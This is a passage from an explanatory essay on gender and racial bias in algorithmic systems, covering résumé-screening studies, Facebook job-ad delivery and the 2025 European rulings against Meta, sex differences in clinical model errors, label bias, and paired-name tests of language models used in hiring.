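Even a proven penalty for the word "women's" would not show that Amazon's tool treated women worse than Amazon's recruiters did. Cowgill (2020) points out in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that a model can give a characteristic a negative weight and still help people who have it, if recruiters penalise it more heavily. Finding out whether the tool treated women worse therefore requires comparing its choices with the recruiters'.

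Cowgill also offers a theory of how a model could improve on the biased decisions it learned from. Recruiters are inconsistent as well as biased, and irrelevant things such as the weather or a sports result can affect their choices. So they sometimes interview people they would usually reject, which gives the employer a record of how such people perform.

In the theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One belongs to a group that the recruiter dislikes but has the better chance of passing the interview, p₁, compared with p₀ for the other. The recruiter picks the disliked candidate in a share q of cases, which is never more than half. The developer then labels everyone who received an offer as a success and everyone else as a failure, including people who never had an interview. On average, the model scores the disliked group at q × p₁ and the other group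 at (1 − q) × p₀. It ranks the better candidates first only if

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose 60% of the disliked group would pass, but only 30% of the other group. The threshold is then one-third: the model favors the disliked candidate only if recruiters pick that candidate more often than this. If they do so 40% of the time, the model scores the disliked candidate 0.24 and the other 0.18, and an employer that follows the model will always interview the better candidate. If they do so only 20% of the time, the scores are 0.12 and 0.24, and the employer will never interview the better candidate. The model is then worse than the recruiters, who made the right choice 20% of the time.

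If both groups are equally good, the threshold is one-half, and biased recruiters never exceed it. Inconsistency therefore helps this kind of model only when prejudice has hidden a real and fairly large difference in quality. A better label would help more. If the developer counted only people who were interviewed, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.3, provided enough of the disliked group had been interviewed. That doesn't help if interviewers are prejudiced too. Cowgill shows that if employers' judgments of performance are prejudiced beyond a certain level, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview removes the bias.

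Cowgill tested a model with the weaker label in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The model's developers had trained it on several hundred thousand past applications, counting an application as a success only if it led to an offer. The inputs covered education, work history, skills and the wording of the résumé. They left out names and, generally, demographic data.

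The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of those 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while recruiters assessed the others in the usual way. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the model's choices anyway. They would have turned down another 30%, who were interviewed only because the model's choices got automatic interviews. Most of the remaining candidates had withdrawn. About 37% of the candidates whom recruiters would have turned down passed the interview. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters liked. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they added and deleted more code per day.

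According to Cowgill, the model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral. This is encouraging, but the draft gives no figure for women, and some of its other results are still placeholders. The random draw could only add interviews, and applicants whom the model scored below 10% still went to the recruiters, so the experiment can't show what would happen to women if an employer let the model reject people.

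The experiment also suggests that recruiters who look at a model's recommendations, as Amazon's reportedly did, may end up following them. Recruiters agreed with 85% of the model's choices when they knew the model had made them, and with 60% when they judged candidates independently.

### A comparison with results by gender

Li and colleagues report figures for women from a study of 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters reject about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. Li and colleagues trained models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then used each model to select as many of the later applicants as the recruiters had interviewed.

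Li and colleagues trained the models only on interviewed applicants, labeled by whether the company eventually hired them. They wanted to avoid counting applicants whom recruiters had turned away as failures, because that confuses the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality.

Their first model simply chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Like most hiring software, it learned little about the kinds of people it did not select. The second model was designed to learn about them, by adding a bonus for being unusual:

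score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data, which makes the prediction less certain. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the results of each model's choices to its training data. They could do this only for applicants the recruiters had also interviewed.

| Who made the choice | Women among those chosen | Black or Hispanic people among those chosen | Share the company hired, or would hire |
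|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 34% | 9.4% | 10% |
| First model | 41% | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with the bonus | 38% | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Women were 34% of the later applicants, so the recruiters had selected men and women at almost the same rate. The first model would have selected women at about 1.3 times the rate for men. Men's rate would then be roughly three-quarters of women's, below the American four-fifths guideline. The models' inputs included gender, race and ethnicity, but Li and colleagues report that versions without those inputs still chose more women than the recruiters did.

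The first model was much worse for Black and Hispanic applicants and would have cut their share of interviews by more than half. The company's past hiring is a likely reason. Over the whole period, women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires, while Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires. As in the worked example, a model can learn a penalty only if past results contain a gap. But these shares don't account for qualifications, so they can't show whether the managers were fair to women.

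The figures for women reliably show whom each model would have chosen, because Li and colleagues had every applicant's gender. The hiring rates are less certain. No recruiter used the models, so the researchers estimated the rates from interviewed applicants who resembled the models' choices. These estimates would overstate the models' success if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not record.

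Li and colleagues tested for that problem by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had randomly assigned applicants. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden weaknesses, applicants approved by strict recruiters should have been more likely to get hired than those approved by lenient ones. They weren't, which makes the estimates more credible.

The label is still the company's own judgement, so the models would copy any prejudice that its managers showed after the interview. Job performance would be a more direct test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among people with ratings, those whom the models scored higher tended to perform better, though the relationship was often not statistically significant. The applicants recruiters favoured most tended to get worse ratings. Li and colleagues warn that such a small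 and selected group cannot settle the question.

Both studies suggest that a model trained on past hiring can be better for women than the recruiters it would replace. But neither measured how many qualified men and women the models missed, so they don't show whether false-negative rates were equal. Li and colleagues list credit scoring and loan approval among the decisions where their approach might help.

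### Who gets to see a job advertisement

A résumé screener affects only the people who apply, and advertising platforms influence who applies. In a survey that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights commissioned, 96% of Dutch employers used social media or online recruitment platforms to publicize vacancies.

Each time someone opens Facebook, the platform auctions the advertising space. An ad's chance of winning depends largely on the advertiser's bid and on a model's estimate of how likely that person is to respond. The model learns from whether users clicked on earlier ads, much as a hiring model learns from managers' past decisions.

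Suppose an employer will pay $2 for each click, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Showing the ad to a man is then worth 6 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 4 cents. If rival advertisers offer 5 cents to reach either, only men will see the ad. Prices can have the same effect without any difference in clicks. If 3% of each group would click, but rivals offer 5 cents to reach a man and 7 cents to reach a woman, the employer again reaches only men, though it did not ask for a male audience in either case.

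For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it equally at men and women. The platform showed it to over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. The study found evidence that ad prices contributed to the gap. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system designed to keep costs down will show a gender-neutral ad to more men. A lender that advertises on such a platform could lose potential female customers in the same way, and its records would not list them as refusals.

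In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that an ad's content also affects who sees it. They bought Facebook ads for various jobs and specified the same target audience for each. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached a 90% male audience, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85% female audience.

These differences could have arisen because men and women clicked on different ads. To check, Ali and colleagues ran ads with stereotypically male or female pictures that they had made almost transparent. People saw a blank space, but software could still read the image. The audiences remained skewed, so the platform must have been predicting interest from the picture itself. Ali and colleagues also found that ads with larger daily budgets reached a smaller share of men, which fits Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that women cost more to reach.

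OnLabor, a blog about labour law, describes how the construction company Dolese Bros. advertised jobs in rural Oklahoma through a special portal that Facebook had revised. About 20,000 people saw the ad, and 87% of them were men. According to OnLabor, the model predicted who would apply from the characteristics of current construction workers, over 95% of whom are men. Women made up a larger share of the ad's audience than of the trade. The case is evidence of unequal outcomes, but it doesn't show how many qualified women would have applied if they had seen the ad.

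Some discrimination in job ads comes from advertisers. The campaign group Global Witness submitted test ads that deliberately excluded women or people over 55, and Facebook approved them, though the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. Facebook has since made such discrimination harder, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that one of its changes removed the option to target job ads by gender. But campaigners argue that the delivery algorithm undermines this change, because it can skew the audience even when the advertiser excludes no one. *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, an article in the trade magazine HRD, cites a Global Witness test in which 91% of the people shown ads for mechanics were men.

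In 2025, two European equality bodies found Facebook's owner, Meta, responsible for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued its decision on 18 February. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had brought the case with Global Witness, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

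The Institute found that Facebook mainly showed ads for "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this. Dotto reports for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had already changed the algorithm for such ads in the United States, though not worldwide, so a technical remedy was available.

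France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar decision on 10 October. It found that Meta's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done.

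Meta did not comment specifically on the campaigners' complaints when they filed them. It publicly rejected the French decision in November, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In a copy of the story on LexisNexis, a spokesperson said the company was "assessing our options".

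## Clinical models with too few women or the wrong target

A model trained to predict illness rather than managers' hiring choices can still miss disease more often in women than in men. It may have been trained on too few women, or it may apply one cut-off to men and women whose readings differ. Sometimes its training records omit illnesses that doctors overlooked in women. A model can also be trained on the wrong target, and the best-documented case concerns race.

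### Too few women in the training data

A simple model fits best the patients who are most numerous in its training data. Suppose a disease affects some measurement differently in men and women, so the best weight for it is a in men and b in women, and the measurement varies equally widely in both. A linear model that must use one weight for everyone settles on an average, where s is the share of women in the training data:

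weight = (1 − s) × a + s × b

The extra squared error this causes for women is proportional to (1 − s)². This extra error is 56% as large when women are a quarter of the patients as when the data contain no women, and 25% as large when they are half. If a and b are equal, the share of women makes no difference.

A neural network can avoid this compromise because it can detect a patient's sex from an image and learn a separate pattern for each sex. It then needs enough images of women to learn their pattern, so the number of women in the training data matters as well as their share.

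In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training data to test its effect on classifier performance. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images in each training set. The sets were the same size, and the men's and women's images contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so different disease rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and measured AUC separately for men and women.

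Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when women supplied a quarter of the images, their average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set, and the same was true of men when they were the minority. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex, so including more women did not noticeably harm men. Two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays, from Stanford, showed the same tendency. Larrazabal and colleagues' tests show that the loss was consistent, but it could still be small, and they present its size only in charts.

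About 44% of the NIH images and 40% of Stanford's are of women, well above the 25% at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a loss in performance. Under-representation is therefore not an obvious explanation when a model trained on these collections works worse for women.

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the share of women was only part of the explanation. It used one scan per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184. For collapsed lung, the AUC was higher for men in the NIH data even when the network was trained only on women. In the Stanford data, the AUC was higher for women.

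One theory was that the gap arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped the bottom two-fifths off every image, which removed the breasts, but the gap remained. They also trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. A difference in anatomy should have produced similar gaps in both collections, so the cause is probably in the NIH images or their labels.

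*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, as one possible cause. Networks more often missed a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, so they did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. If men and women in a test set have drains at different rates, the network will make more errors for one sex, no matter how many women were in its training data.

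Skin images give mixed results too. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to spot skin cancer on seven mixes of men and women, then tested them on equal numbers of each. An ordinary network did clearly better for men when they made up 95% or all of the training data, but about equally well for both sexes when women made up 95%. The researchers ran each mix only five times and did no significance tests. The gaps were also generally smaller on images from two other collections.

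Raumanns and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Sies and colleagues of a commercial skin-cancer product. The product's training data were also mostly male, but it showed no significant difference between the sexes. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. The commercial network was trained on more than 150,000 images and theirs on about 3,500, so only about 180 of their images showed women's skin when men made up 95%. A lender with millions of customers may have plenty of data on women even if most of its borrowers are men.

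The share of women in the training data who are ill can also matter, apart from the number of women. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes models that look for narrowed leg arteries in scans made with light and ultrasound. Depending on the training set, the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or found only in men. A model trained on a skewed set can learn to treat being a woman as evidence of health. Because the test pool was only 40, the study is better evidence that this shortcut can arise than of how much harm it does.

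### One cut-off for men and women

Suppose a blood test for some disease gives an average reading of 60 in sick men and 50 in sick women, and the readings in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. A doctor who diagnoses only people with readings above 50 will miss 16% of the sick men and 50% of the sick women.

These figures don't show whether the test itself is worse for women. That depends on the readings of healthy people.

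| | Men | Women, if healthy women average 30 | Women, if healthy women average 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading when sick | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Average reading when healthy | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Sick people missed at a cut-off of 50 | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Healthy people wrongly diagnosed | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

If healthy women average 30, all women's readings are 10 points lower than men's. The test then distinguishes sick from healthy equally well in both sexes, and a cut-off of 40 for women would give them the same error rates as men. A shared cut-off of 45 wouldn't close the gap, because the doctor would miss 7% of the sick men and 31% of the sick women.

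If healthy women average 40, the test is less informative for women. If the doctor lowered their cut-off to 40, he or she would miss fewer sick women (16%) but wrongly diagnose half of the healthy ones, so only a better test would help.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that most chest X-ray models resemble the case where all women's readings are shifted. They built 117 models by combining nine existing image networks with 13 findings, and gave each model a single cut-off. In four of the five collections where they compared the sexes, no model's AUC differed significantly between men and women. In the fifth, 8 of 54 models' AUCs did. Seven of those eight were models for enlarged hearts, and they ranked women more accurately than men.

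Error rates at the cut-off differed much more often. False-alarm rates differed significantly between men and women in 93 of the 117 models on X-rays from Boston and in 55 on X-rays from Stanford, but in none of the 54 models tested on NIH images. On the Boston scans, the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed disease in 102 models, compared with about 59 expected by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that the models share patients and image networks, so the 117 results are not independent.

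A model can have a lower AUC for women than for men without missing more of their disease. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network tested on Stanford's X-rays had an AUC of 0.798 for women and 0.853 for men. At its cut-off, the network missed 22% of women with disease and 25% of men with disease. It did worse for women on false alarms, wrongly flagging 43% of women without disease, compared with 20% of men without disease.

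Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, found the opposite combination in models that predict liver disease, mainly from blood tests. They used a public dataset of 583 patients in India, 142 of them women, that other researchers had already used to build many models. They rebuilt four standard types of model and tested each on 100 random splits of the data.

| Model | Women's false-negative rate minus men's, original data | Men's false-positive rate minus women's, original data | Women's false-negative rate minus men's, balanced data |
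|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 points | 7.4 points | 12.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 points | 18.2 points | 29.2 points |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 points | 7.4 points | −4.6 points |
| Naïve Bayes | 19.3 points | 8.2 points | 19.8 points |

On the original data, every model missed disease in a larger share of ill women than ill men, though the difference for the support vector machine could be due to chance. Every model also wrongly diagnosed disease in a larger share of healthy men than healthy women. The logistic regression's AUC was only 2.9 points lower for women, so much of its 24-point gap in missed disease probably came from where the cut-off fell.

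A shared cut-off may not be the only reason. The models used sex as an input, and 65% of the women in the data had liver disease, compared with 73% of the men. A model that learns this difference will give a woman a slightly lower score than a man with the same blood results.

Straw and Wu also balanced the data by adding synthetic records until there were as many women as men. The gap between women and men in missed disease narrowed for the random forest, widened for logistic regression and reversed for the support vector machine. The balancing method may have contributed to these mixed results. It increased the number of female records from 142 to 595, and only 31% of those showed liver disease, compared with 54% of the male records. A model trained on this data would learn that women are much less likely than men to have liver disease, which was not true of the real patients.

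The small number of women limits what the study can show. A test set with 30% of the patients would contain about 28 women with liver disease, so each missed case would add three to four percentage points to their false-negative rate. Repeating the test 100 times averages out chance differences between splits, but every split draws on the same 142 women. The gap might be much smaller or absent at other hospitals.

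The evidence on heart disease models is similar. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports that models missed disease more often in women and, in 13 of 16 experiments, gave significantly more false alarms in men.

Some diseases may be harder to predict in women even with separate rules. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that doctors often estimate liver risk with scores that use the same cut-offs for both sexes, and cites evidence that the best cut-off for one of those scores is lower in women. The paper trained separate models to predict fatty liver disease in men and women, but the women's model was still less accurate. A possible reason, it suggests, is that health records rarely include risk factors specific to women, such as the number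 of pregnancies. As in the column of the table where healthy women average 40, changing the cut-off would not be enough.

### Models that work equally well, or better for women

Other recent studies have found small differences between the sexes or results that favour women. *High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure* (2025) used data on more than 400,000 people in Britain. Its five models scored slightly higher for women (0.80 to 0.82) than for men (0.78 to 0.80) on the C-statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time. This study is much larger than the one on liver disease, so its figures are more reliable, though they concern a different illness.

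The difference can be larger when a clinic uses an old risk score on new patients. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) tested five scores that predict raised blood sugar, and their overall error was smaller for women in every group of patients. In one group, the number of cases predicted by the clinical version of the Framingham score was 105% of the actual number among women but 64% among men. A clinic using that score without adjustment would have underestimated men's risk by about a third.

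Balanced training data don't guarantee equal results either. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* describes a network that was better at recognising the disease in women's brain scans than in men's. Raumanns and colleagues note that it was trained on equal numbers of men and women.

Two other studies from 2026 found little difference between men and women. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the predicted number of cases matched the actual number for both men and women. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* reports generally small differences in AUC for a model that predicts how well nursing-home residents will manage daily activities.

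General-purpose AI models have also shown modest gender gaps. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their AUCs for detecting enlarged hearts were 0.013 to 0.030 higher for men, and they missed similar shares of men and women with the condition. The largest difference for this condition was in Gemini's false alarms. It wrongly flagged 60% of women without an enlarged heart, compared with 51% of men without one.

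Reducing one gap between women and men can widen another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a pneumonia model's false alarm rate was initially 7.3 percentage points higher for women than for men, and its rate of missed cases was 2 points higher. An attempt to make the model fairer cut the first gap to 2.5 points but increased the second to 5.6. The test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of either remaining gap.

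A lender would have to measure the errors in its own model, because these results don't show whether that model will misjudge women or treat both sexes equally.

### When doctors have already missed the disease

All these error rates depend on accurate records of who was ill. The accuracy of such records became the main point of dispute over the best-known study of missed disease in chest X-rays.

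In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the NIH, separately and combined (707,626 images in total). They measured how often the networks labelled X-rays "no finding" for patients who had a disease. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom doctors should see first, these patients could wait longer for treatment.

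Women with a disease were wrongly labeled "no finding" more often than men in the Boston, Stanford and combined data, but less often in the NIH data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the NIH hospital is unusual because it admits patients with an illness its researchers are studying. The "no finding" label also covered different diseases there.

In every collection, the sex whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this pattern must reflect selective underdiagnosis, because a network that was simply less accurate for women would make more errors of both kinds. But they used a shared cut-off, which can produce the same pattern when one group's scores are lower overall.

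They also found that a negative result tended to be more reliable for women than for men, which they attribute to differences in how common disease was. Chouldechova's equation describes how such differences can bring fairness measures into conflict.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not establish the cause of the gaps, partly because the mix of patients differed between groups. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. When groups differ this much, a single cut-off will give them different error rates even if disease looks the same in everyone.

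*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, on the Boston X-rays, the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. If the men and women in a dataset differ in age, that could therefore create part of a gap between the sexes.

The labels are a more serious problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are ill, and doctors recognise the illness in all of the men but only 80 of the women. A model that copies the doctors misses 20 ill women, but if researchers test it against the doctors' records, it appears to make no mistakes. A model that correctly identifies all 200 patients appears biased, because the test counts false alarms for 20 women and no men.

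Software had also turned radiologists' reports into labels in these collections. For the "no finding" label, Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement with radiologists. Weng and colleagues note that such software can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding", even when the previous scan showed disease.

Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the networks were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may already be biased, but maintain that rates of missed disease should be equal even when a disease is less common in one group. That is a reasonable standard for a hospital deciding whether to use a model, since a patient wrongly given the all-clear may go untreated whatever caused the error. The cause matters more when fixing the problem, because a hospital can adjust a cut-off to suit its patients but would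 need experts to re-examine the images to find disease that doctors had missed.

Some diagnoses are missing because the patients were never tested. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) explains that researchers may record these patients as healthy, even though nobody checked them for the disease. The hiring model in Cowgill's experiment had a similar flaw, because its developers counted people who were never interviewed as failures. A lender would make the same mistake if it recorded the applicants it refused as defaulters.

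*Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* (2026) describes a possible example involving sex. Women were 46% of the patients but only 42% of the recorded cases of heart injury around the time of surgery, so their recorded rate was about 85% of men's. If the true rates were equal and doctors had found every case in men, about 15% of women's cases would be missing from the records. The paper does not establish whether women had fewer injuries or doctors detected fewer of them. The models' performance differed only slightly between men and women, but this comparison would not reveal unrecorded cases.

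### Predicting cost instead of need

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because Black patients have less access to care, less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

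Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,000 a year to the cost of caring for patients with good access to treatment, but only $700 for patients with poor access. A health system offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $5,000. Patients with good access qualify with five conditions, while those with poor access need eight, even if the model predicts everyone's costs perfectly. If it predicted the number of conditions instead, with a cutoff of five, patients in both groups would qualify with five.

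Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity in the real system would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

As with a biased hiring label, an accuracy check would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients.

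The study concerns race, so it is not evidence that the model treated women unfairly. It is still the best-documented case of a mistaken label because the researchers could examine a model in use. They explain in their introduction (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that outsiders can only guess why an algorithm produces a disparity unless they have its training data and know what it predicts and how. Nobody outside Amazon had that information about its résumé screener.

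According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the model's manufacturer also confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that a more direct measure of need can make such a model fairer and more accurate.

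A model that predicts default has less of this problem, but a lender could choose a worse label. If it trained a model to predict the profit from each customer, and women tended to borrow smaller amounts, the model could score women lower than men who were equally likely to repay.

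## Language models that read résumés and care notes

A large language model can rank job applicants without being trained on an employer's past hiring decisions. Its developer trains it to predict the next word in a very large collection of general text, then trains it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. An employer can give it a job description and some résumés and ask whom to interview. A care provider can likewise ask it to summarise someone's care notes.

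Because the employer supplies no labels, the model can't learn a preference from that employer's managers, as Amazon's tool probably did. Its associations between gender and work come from the general text it was trained on and from tuning. Unless somebody removes names and pronouns, it can also use them to identify gender instead of relying on weak proxies.

### The paired test

Economists have long tested human recruiters by sending out invented résumés that differ in only one respect, such as the name, and comparing the replies. Researchers now test language models the same way, showing a model one document twice and changing only the name, pronouns or stated gender. If the model's answers differ more than chance would explain, its answers depend on gender.

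When the model has to answer yes or no, most pairs get the same answer twice. The gap between men and women depends only on the other pairs:

gap = (pairs where only the man gets a yes − pairs where only the woman does) ÷ all pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a gap of 1.92 percentage points in men's favour for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chat model from OpenAI. Only the man got a yes in 1,750 pairs, and only the woman in 827. Those figures imply about 48,000 pairs, so the answers differed in about 5% of them. The gap understates how often they differed because nearly a third of the differences favoured women, partly cancelling those that favoured men.

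Some researchers add a third copy with no name to see whether a model rewards one gender or penalises the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used this method and found that a fast version of Google's Gemini rated an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A fast version of Anthropic's Claude rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either kind of name, and a fast version of DeepSeek did so only with women's names. Comparing only men's names with women's would have missed much of this.

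A paired test changes only the name on a résumé, so it doesn't measure the effect of other differences between real men's and women's résumés. For example, a man's résumé that mentions the Eagle Scouts still mentions them under a woman's name. The test also can't provide a false-negative rate, because nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well.

### Matching résumés to job descriptions

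Some screening methods use a language model only to measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. An embedding model converts each document into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how well two lists, a and b, match is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. The similarity is 1 if both arrows point the same way. The employer then reads only the résumés with the highest similarity.

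In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models derived from the open model Mistral-7B. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added first names to each résumé from a set of 120 typical of Black or White men or women, always with the surname Williams. They made more than three million comparisons and checked whether men's and women's names appeared equally often among the best matches.

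Across 27 tests, covering three models and nine occupations, the models significantly favoured women's names in only three (11.1%). This is the share of tests, not the share of places that went to women. In the other 24 tests, the models either favoured men's names or showed no significant difference.

The preference for men also varied with race. White men and White women had fairly similar selection rates, while Black women did much better than Black men. The results also depended on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan matched names by how common they are in a large body of text, and a different way of matching changed whether Black or White names came out ahead in most tests. The gender result might be just as sensitive to how names are matched.

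A very small difference in score is probably enough to change a candidate's position in such a ranking. Résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from other occupations, so two candidates from the same occupation may be almost tied. Using shorter résumés, in which the name makes up more of the text, could increase the number of biased results by 22.2%.

### Scoring and choosing candidates

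Tests of chat models have mostly found a preference for women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues put randomly chosen names on résumés and asked OpenAI's GPT to score each résumé from 0 to 100. Résumés with women's names scored slightly higher. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the race and gender effects in the published version of that study as mild, at 1–2%.

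The preference was clearer when models had to choose between two candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 chat models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The study covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable decisions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

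The swap rules out several other explanations. A model that always picked the better CV, or always picked the first candidate listed, would choose the man once and the woman once. Only a preference linked to the names moves the result away from 50%. A result of 56.9% means that the share of pairs in which the woman won both rounds was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did.

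Most models tended to pick the first candidate, so an employer that always listed men first would get different results from one that always listed women first. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender increased the preference for women. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the models chose men and women equally often.

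Rozado also asked the models to rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women's average scores were higher by only a negligible amount. The two results are compatible because a tiny difference in score can decide the choice between two similar CVs. Suppose the difference between a model's ratings of two CVs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a woman's name adds 0.09 points. The model would then choose the woman in Φ(0.09/0.5), or about 57%, of comparisons.

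The bonus would change fewer outcomes if the candidates were less evenly matched. Language models wrote all of Rozado's CVs, and if those were more alike than real applicants' CVs, the test would overstate how often a name decides the outcome.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 13 models, including some newer ones. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable gap, and the other ten favoured women. The largest gap was 5.8 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku, followed by 2.12 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

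Some chat models favour men. Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi tested mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from India, running more than 40 million simulations. They gave six models the text of each advertisement and asked them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman (The Register, 2025). The models recommended men more often, especially for higher-paying jobs, according to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* (2025). The models had little besides gender to base a choice on, so their answers probably reflect which jobs they associate with men.

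### What happens when the prompt is realistic

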